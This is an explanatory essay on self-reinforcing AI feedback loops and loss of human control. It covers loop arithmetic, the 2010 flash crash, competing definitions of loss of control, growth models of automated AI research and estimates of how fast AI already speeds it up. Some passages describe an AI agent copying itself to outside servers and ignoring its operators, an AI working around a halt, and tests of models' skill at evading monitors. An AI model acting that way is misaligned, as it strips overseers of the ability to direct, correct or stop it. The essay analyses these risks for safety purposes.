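# Can self-reinforcing AI feedback loops be limited or reversed before humans lose control?

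## Feedback loops, loss of control and the time left to act

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their current systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and grade results, and a better system can do more of that work. Revenue from AI also buys computing power, which is used to build better AI that earns more revenue. And when people hand a task to AI, they lose practice at it, which makes the next handover easier. Each of these is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as an input. Some researchers fear that such loops could leave people unable to direct, correct or stop AI. Others expect the loops to slow down by themselves or leave plenty of time to respond. Much of the disagreement is about two properties of all loops, gain and delay.

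### Gain and delay

A loop is self-reinforcing when each round enlarges the next, as with interest on savings. It is self-correcting when each round pushes back against the last, as with a thermostat. One line of arithmetic captures the simplest version of both:

x(next) = m + g·x

Here x is the present size of some activity, m is a steady push from outside, and g is the gain, or how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. x settles if g is below 1 and keeps growing if g is 1 or more. If m = 1 and x starts at zero, then with g = 0.5, x runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settles at 2, which is m/(1 − g). This loop reinforces itself, but it only doubles the outside push. With g = 1.2, x runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, reaches about 26 at the tenth round and about 187 at the twentieth, and never settles.

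A loop with a negative gain is self-correcting. With g = −0.5, x overshoots, then falls back and settles at two thirds. With g = −1.2, each correction is larger than the error before it, so the swings grow. Knowing whether a loop is self-reinforcing or self-correcting is therefore not enough to tell whether it is stable.

Delay is the time one trip around the loop takes. Ten rounds at a gain of 1.2 add up to about 26 times the first step whether each round takes a second or a year, but people have time to meet and decide on a response only if the rounds are slow. The systems analyst Donella Meadows included both delay and gain in her ranking of twelve places to intervene in a system, in which a lower number means a more effective place. She ranked the length of delays relative to how fast the system changes ninth, the strength of self-correcting loops eighth, and the gain of self-reinforcing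 loops seventh.

The equation makes feedback loops look easier to reverse than they usually are. If the gain drops from 1.2 to 0.5 after the tenth round, x falls from 26 to 14, then to 8, and continues towards 2. Slowing the loop undoes its effects because the value x settles at doesn't depend on its earlier values, whereas real processes are usually changed by what has already happened.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

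American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes that afternoon. The case is useful because regulators reconstructed it almost second by second.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It therefore sent more sell orders as volume rose, as Rooney (2010) reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*. Prices fell, other automated traders bought and sold faster, and volume rose again.

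As a rough calculation, suppose each contract the program sold led to k contracts of trading over the next minute. The gain of the volume loop was then 0.09k, which exceeds 1 only if k is above about 11. The 9% rule could not have caused runaway selling without strong reactions from other programs. This fits Berman's (2011) account in *Market Structure* that steady pressure from one large order set off a chain reaction among other algorithms. Berman was then an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it.

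The E-Mini lost 5.2% between 2:40 and 2:45:28, according to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the House of Representatives* (Gensler, 2010). Gensler then headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28, a safety device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

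Three different things happened here, and discussions of AI safeguards often run them together.

Gensler described the software that detected the danger, a trading engine that looks for a series of waiting orders that could trigger one another and pauses the market when it finds one. The engine could do this without anyone understanding the crash. People understood it only much later, with preliminary findings dated 18 May and full findings dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

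Bounding a loop means keeping its effects below a set level or speed while it continues to run, and the pause did that. It gave buyers time to place new orders but did not switch off the sell program, which kept selling as prices recovered and finished at around 2:51. The timing strongly suggests that the halt broke the spiral, though this was one event and nobody can rerun it without the halt. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses.

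Reversing a loop means returning to an earlier state after the loop has had effects, and here it took a separate decision. While the E-Mini recovered, many individual shares kept falling, and some traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, according to *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC. After the event, the exchanges decided to cancel only trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 price, so a sale at 55% below that price still stood.

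The shares kept falling partly because of other people's safeguards. Berman explained that many market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had their own automatic stops, which took them out of the market when prices moved too fast. Each stop protected one firm, but together they removed buyers, while investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops far enough, added sellers. A safeguard in one part of a system can therefore speed up a feedback loop in another.

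The E-Mini was about as easy a feedback loop to stop as exists. It traded on a single electronic system, whose operator could see every order, had the authority to halt trading and had written the rule beforehand. A mistaken halt would have interrupted trading for only five seconds. Every trade was recorded with an account number. Trading in shares was already harder to stop. Schapiro testified that the New York Stock Exchange handled only about 26% of the volume in its own listed stocks. Others, including 13 public exchanges, more than 30 private "dark pools" and over 200 broker-dealers, handled the rest.

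AI development is even harder to halt or reverse. Several companies in several countries run it, no operator sees all of it, and there is no ledger of its effects that would let anyone cancel them. Once a developer posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. A capable AI system might also anticipate a halt and work around it, which the sell program could not do.

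### Five loops in AI, and the oldest argument about them

The research loop draws the most concern. AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if humans contribute less with each generation, until they do little or nothing. A slower loop involves chips. AI helps engineers design and manufacture better processors, which are then used to train better AI, though factories still take years to build. Competition and investment form another loop, since each company's progress gives its rivals a reason to spend more and its investors a reason to fund it. Models also learn from text, code and judgements that earlier models produced, so a flaw in one generation can pass into the next. People who rely on AI lose the skills, staff and procedures they would need to manage without it, which makes them rely on it more.

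These loops have very different delays. A research experiment can take hours, while it may take a decade for an institution's staff to forget how it used to work. The loops also overlap, because investment pays for the chips that the research loop runs on.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described the research loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under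 control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reprint with the rest of the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but not its gain, meaning the size of each improvement relative to the one before. If each new machine brings only half the improvement that the previous one did, the gain is 0.5 and progress levels off. Growth models and measurements are needed to determine whether improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. Good's premise is also stronger than necessary. A system that can do only part of a researcher's job already closes the loop if people do the rest, so the loop can start long before any machine outperforms everyone at everything.

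Good's closing condition raises the separate question of control, since "explosion" describes only the speed of progress. Humans could, at least in principle, firmly direct fast progress, and they could also lose control slowly.

### What counts as losing control

Writers on AI use "loss of control" for different events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

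*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control by its outcome, as the point when the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" what the system does. It also summarises a 2025 US Senate bill with a much broader definition, which includes any AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, the bill's definition covers even minor errors, such as a chatbot answering in French when asked for English.

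Most loss-of-control scenarios differ in two ways. The loss can be active, where the AI system undermines human oversight, or passive, where people stop exercising it. It can also be sudden, as when a system breaks out of a laboratory, or gradual, as reliance grows over years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think gradual loss is more likely. Barrett and colleagues add, from safety engineering, that a system can leave its safe range even when every component works exactly as its makers intended. This happened in the flash crash, when the sell program followed its instructions throughout.

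Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control then comes in degrees and always belongs to someone, at some level, so a company may lose control of one product while its government keeps control of the industry. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts their affairs badly enough. This definition is so broad that loss of control has been happening for as long as people have had goals, and the term no longer singles out the cases that cannot be repaired.

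Two hypothetical cases show the differences. In one, an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and ignores its operators for three weeks, until they find and delete every copy. In the other, a ministry pays welfare benefits through an AI system that follows instructions. The ministry can cancel the contract at any time, but it never will, because the officials who knew the old procedures have retired and no minister would accept months without payments.

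| Definition | Rogue agent, stopped after three weeks | Ministry that could drop its AI but never would |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, during the three weeks | No, since the ministry can shut the model down |
| International AI Safety Report | Only if no clear way back existed at the time | Doubtful, since officials remain in charge on paper |
| US Senate bill | Yes, from the first disobeyed instruction | No, while the system follows orders |
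| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes for any harm the operators could neither contain nor undo | No, until something goes wrong that officials cannot undo |
| Chin and colleagues | Partly: the operators lost it, society did not | Depends on whether the ministry can still change its goals and reach them |

Most of the definitions handle the rogue agent tolerably well but miss the ministry, because they depend on whether a switch exists and not on the consequences of using it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a better test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only if the realistic means of restoring human agency are also gone. People who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It therefore matters why nobody at the ministry cancels the system. If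 it works well and officials would replace it if it started to fail, they have control and are choosing not to exercise it. Their right to cancel is only a formality if they would keep even a failing system because the alternative is worse.

Loss of control, in both cases, can be defined as a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, and in which regaining that ability is very hard or impossible. The rogue agent was a serious incident that fell short of this, while the ministry may have lost control of its own systems without any incident. The threshold is higher for society as a whole, because one ministry can borrow staff and software from another unless all of them have made the same bargain.

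### The timing condition

The moment after which no available action restores human control is the point of no return, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A safeguard that relies on people responding to a danger works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time left before the point of no return

with both sides counted from the moment the danger begins. The left-hand side follows the stages of any control process, which Chin and colleagues call sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each can fail in its own way: the indicators lag, the decision-makers freeze, or the action comes at the wrong moment.

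For the E-Mini, detection was automatic, the exchange had made the decision when it wrote the rule, and the action lasted five seconds. Individual shares had no such market-wide rule. The SEC published a proposal within two weeks, and exchanges began to install common circuit breakers a little over six weeks after the half-hour crash. That was fast for regulation, but it would have been too late if the damage had been permanent.

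In the simple loop, the condition becomes hard to meet when the gain is above 1. Suppose that g = 1.2 and the point of no return lies at x = 100. The loop crosses it in the seventeenth round. An alarm set at half that level goes off in the fourteenth, leaving three rounds to act. If the limit were 200, the loop would take four more rounds to cross it. Keeping the limit at 100 but lowering the gain to 1.1 adds nine rounds. On these numbers, slowing the loop provides more time than doubling the limit, which agrees with Meadows' ranking.

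Unlike in the example, where somebody knows where the limit is, in reality nobody observes the right-hand side of the condition. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, and by then the window for prevention may have closed. There are also no past cases that could be used to estimate how much warning there would be.

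Huang and colleagues try to measure the risk in advance with a score. They test models for misaligned motives (aims that diverge from what people intended), harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitors, then multiply the three results because they reason that danger requires all three. Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases, where failure meant completing a harmful task without a monitoring model catching it. For single models in single scenarios, the correlation was weaker, at 0.57. This is decent evidence that tests like these can rank models by risk inside a simulation. The study can't estimate when humans might lose control, because no model in it had caused such a loss.

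Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can monitor, constrain and interrupt, but they concede that there is no agreed unit for measuring either. Measuring the trend in this gap would also not be enough to show whether humans are safe from losing control, because a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin and a constant one may already be unsafe.

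The point of no return can also move, because it depends on which actions are still available. A ministry can delay it by keeping a few people trained in the old procedures, and brings it closer by letting the last of them retire, even if the AI system stays the same. Developers, regulators and users therefore have some influence over both how long they need to respond and how long they have. They can respond faster by choosing their trigger and action beforehand, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did, and they can gain time by lowering the gain of the loop or by keeping a way to reverse course. They cannot wait until they know how much time is left. The exchange did not know either, and set its trigger to go off early because a false alarm would do little harm. A false alarm does much more harm to a company that halts a research program while its rivals carry on, which gives the company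 a reason to set its trigger later.

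## When AI research by AI accelerates and when it fades

The research loop might slow down by itself as discoveries get harder to make, which would make deliberate limits less urgent. Most analyses of whether this would happen start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

### The growth model

Let S stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Its growth rate is

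(dS/dt)/S = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same team's progress slows by about 30% each time S doubles.

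While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S and the equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S = k′ · S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Researchers call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which makes it the gain of the research loop. At r = 1.4, one doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort, which then yields 1.4 further doublings of efficiency.

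Suppose the first doubling takes six months and β = 0.5. If r = 1.4, then λ = 0.7, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, at which point S is infinite. If r = 0.8, then λ = 0.4, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
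| Length of the first doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Length of the twentieth doubling | 0.4 months | 6 months | 22 months |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times better | 35 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| Time until software is about 1,000,000 times better | 43 months | 120 months | 251 months |

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls but S keeps rising, because earlier discoveries remain in use. Progress can still be fast in the first year after automation, so a value of r below 1 would be little comfort during that time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, includes a case with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in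 a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

The 46 months in the example come from applying the equation far beyond the conditions it describes. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, chips can run only so fast, and any fixed set of chips can do only so much useful work. As software approaches such limits, r has to fall below 1, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

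A growth curve that reaches infinity can still be a useful model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it with exponential growth, which describes the early stages of many processes well but never how they end. If the limits are many orders of magnitude away, the accelerating curve could be accurate for a short time and over an enormous range of capabilities. Ord also points out that some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen to 100%.

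Nobody knows how far away the limits are. Forethought argues that they are probably well above the first systems able to automate AI research, since developers will most likely train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that learning could become much more efficient, but r could drop below 1 long before learning reaches its limits. Ord lists several ceilings that a loop might hit early, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and a shortage of training data on subjects people rarely write down.

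### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Forethought relies mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

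Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimate of r twice. They first raised it to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips grew quickly in the past but stays fixed in the scenario they were studying. Each adjustment is largely a matter of judgement and could change r by a factor of about two, and the final range has 1 in the middle.

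Chan and colleagues, including Eth, Davidson and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a fading loop, because it lies entirely above 1.

From these values they calculate how fast progress could become after full automation:

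1. The averages over the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39.
2. Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. A tenfold growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software currently improves.
5. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

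By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But in Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72, and about 31 months with the β of 0.5 used in the example above, so the five weeks would still come, but months later.

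The calculation also assumes that r stays constant while software becomes several hundred times more efficient, and that computing power and data don't run short. It could also underestimate the acceleration, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate boost from adding a huge automated workforce. It is best read as an illustration of what r = 1.4 would mean if there were no other constraints.

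Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the data behind r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors in a field. They measured the computation needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the computation needed to run one. Most importantly, computing power grew throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

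Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use figures from AI companies instead. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of all research inputs, including chips. Efficiency and inputs each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. This figure is uncertain because the underlying estimates of software progress range from a factor of 1.5 a year for training small models to a factor of 10 for all stages of development. With inputs tripling, those extremes would put the return at about 0.4 and 2.1.

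Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They estimate that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made research four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. Even that estimate implies an increase of only 9% per point, or a gain of about 0.6, while the loop needs a gain of 1 to sustain itself. This is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the gain may have been higher at the end.

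### The time one generation takes

In the growth equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a successor model before it can contribute to research. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can accelerate to infinity.

If the generation time never drops below one week, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements, because only a finite number of generations fits into any period and each adds a finite improvement. Capability can become infinite in a finite period only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into it. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink fast enough, since their sum never exceeds two years, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on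 do not, since their sum grows without limit. If the times do shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement per generation leads to infinite capability.

Ord thinks there is a limit to how short AI generations can get. Some improvement cycles take seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software around its own model, but these cover only a small part of AI development and would soon stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. If each generation brings a fixed percentage improvement, growth would speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations can get no shorter, and then level off near a ceiling.

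This argument rules out growth to infinity, which hardly anyone expects. It still allows growth faster than exponential, since each generation can bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

The floor matters more in the next few years than in the long run. In the example with r = 1.4, the doubling time falls to three months after five doublings, about 23 months in. Training a leading model can take three months or longer, according to Chan and colleagues. To keep pace from then on, each model trained from scratch would have to bring more than one doubling, or developers would have to improve existing models by quicker methods. Forethought replies that training can get faster too. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, developers can cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain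 left for a better model. That works as long as efficiency keeps improving quickly, but it slows the loop because part of each gain goes into faster training instead of better models.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines delay and growing difficulty in one model. It uses a reproduction number, similar to the one for infectious diseases:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. R has its threshold at 1, like the gain of a simple loop. For instance, if a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, then R is 1.5.

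In this model, extra staff or chips make progress faster without changing R. Progress can therefore be rapid while R is below 1, and a loop with R just above 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time. Delay also limits how fast the loop can grow, because an improvement's effect can at most be multiplied by R in each cycle, however much research a company does. With R = 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effect can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 per year. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher R.

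Self-amplification can also end without anyone stopping it. Burtsev sets the starting capability at 0 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1, with σ = 2/(1 − x) at capability x. If χ·a stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 at x = 0.6 and drops towards zero as x approaches 1. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart self-amplification.

Several companies together can have a self-amplifying loop even when none has one alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gets 0.4 from the other through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1, but an auditor who measured either company in isolation would conclude that its loop was fading. These numbers are invented, as are those in Burtsev's scenarios, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ at a real company.

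### The brakes and the replies to them

**Ideas getting harder to find.** The growth model already includes this slowdown as β, but β may be too low if it comes from a period when computing power was growing. Forethought explains that in such a period, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the latest scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. With a fixed number of chips, there are no new scales to explore. The transformer, the design behind current language models, fits this explanation because it brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when they train with little.

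Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute. Automated researchers could then invent better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to exploit. They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found algorithms suited to growing computing power because companies needed such algorithms. If chips became the scarce resource, researchers would look for algorithms that make better use of them. Nobody can test this counterargument against historical data, because AI research has had no long period in which labour grew quickly and computing power did not.

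**Scarce computing power for experiments.** AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work that did not go directly into released models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour and computing power contributed equally to past research and grew at the same rate, an r of 1.4 measured in that period would fall to 0.7 once only labour kept growing. It would fall further if experiments and labour can't replace each other at all.

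Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the chip time each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But Chan and colleagues note that better software also increases the effective size of the leading models. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of that size, it still needs as much chip time as before. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible in that case.

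Limited computing power may not slow AI research much, because small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers could make such predictions for new ideas, and across ever larger gaps in scale, limited computing power would mostly stop holding them back. However, predicting how a known design behaves at a larger size is easier than predicting whether a new design will work there, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and catch bugs before running them. If nine out of ten experiments are now wasted, perfect selection would make research up to ten times faster, but that gain could not be repeated. How much a deliberate cap on computing power would slow research also depends on whether small experiments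 are enough, which is still unknown.

**Limits on parallel work.** Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. If a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, a million researchers can't finish in a day what a thousand would finish in three years.

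Chan and colleagues warn that the growth model may fail for such huge workforces, citing July 2026 work by the economist Philip Trammell of Stanford University and Epoch AI. Researchers have tested the model on growth of a few percent a year. The λ of 1.40 in the five-week calculation shows the problem, since it implies that a workforce 100 times larger would make progress about 630 times as fast. Eth and Davidson guessed that adding an automated workforce far larger than today's would cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. That is a speed-up of three to six times, which corresponds to a λ below 0.4 even if the workforce grew only a hundredfold. Their guess may also allow for other bottlenecks, but a λ this low would keep r above 1 only if β were lower still.

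AI systems that do research can partly avoid the problem by thinking faster instead of becoming more numerous. A system that does a month's thinking in a day speeds up work that has to happen in sequence, but it still has to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

**Tasks that resist automation.** If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people had to do the remaining 10%, the same staff could complete at most ten times as much research. If AI did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times as much. Automating the last few percent would therefore raise the limit more than all the earlier automation, but that work may include judging which problems are worth working on.

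Something similar happens if AI can improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at and then stalls on the rest. They think these spurts are most likely where results are easy to check. AI might then improve rapidly at research and mathematics without a matching acceleration in most of the economy.

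The counterargument is that fewer and fewer tasks remain to be automated. A theoretical analysis by Davidson and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, finds that growth can still become explosive if the automation of software and hardware research advances fast enough. Each burst of progress might also produce the system that automates the next bottleneck. Nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult, so the analysis shows only that bottlenecks can fail to slow growth.

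**Scarce data.** The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own successful attempts at problems, which works well in mathematics and programming. AI research is fairly well suited to this method because an agent can make a change and measure whether it helps. A shortage of data is more likely to keep slowing progress in biology, where many answers come from slow experiments on living things.

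Scarce computing power is the most plausible reason for r to stay below 1, because it weakens the loop as soon as labour outgrows the supply of chips. Tasks that are hard to automate could delay or interrupt the acceleration, and the time needed to train models limits its speed. But the measurements supporting each of these limits are about as poor as the measurements against it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It added that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

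### The slower loops through chips

So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed, but it won't be. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which AI helps produce more chips.

The chip technology loop may have the highest gain of the three. Forethought estimates that r was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the graphics processors used in AI between 2006 and 2022. An r of 5 means that the cost of computing halved five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Both estimates may be too high, and they are not directly comparable with those for software, because the spending covered laboratories and equipment as well as researchers.

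However, its delay is far longer, because a new design has to go through manufacturing before anyone can use it, and changes to the manufacturing process take years. According to Ord, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, takes decades. In the simple loop of the previous section, a gain of 5 with a three-year delay multiplies a first step by 5 in three years, while a gain of only 1.2 with a three-month delay multiplies it by about 9 in the same time.

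Ord retells an idealised chip loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In it, chips double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those chips do all the design work. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. The example fails in practice because each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and capital than the last, and because building a factory doesn't get faster when its designers think faster.

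In the chip production loop, the money AI earns helps pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. Investors still provide most of the money that AI developers spend, so the loop currently depends on AI's expected earnings as well as its actual earnings. If investors lost confidence, chip purchases could slow even while the technology kept improving.

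In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops sum to more than 1. Three loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough, although each would fade alone. More chips would also ease the limit on experiments. But factories take time to build, so a software acceleration that lasted only a year or two would run mostly on chips from factories that existed when it began.

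## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Whether the research loop accelerates or fades depends on quantities that only AI companies can measure directly, and they publish little of what they know. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings a week later.

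### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free during the project.

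Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the same table of results. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted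 the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The main analysis may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the lower figure could understate real progress. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio.

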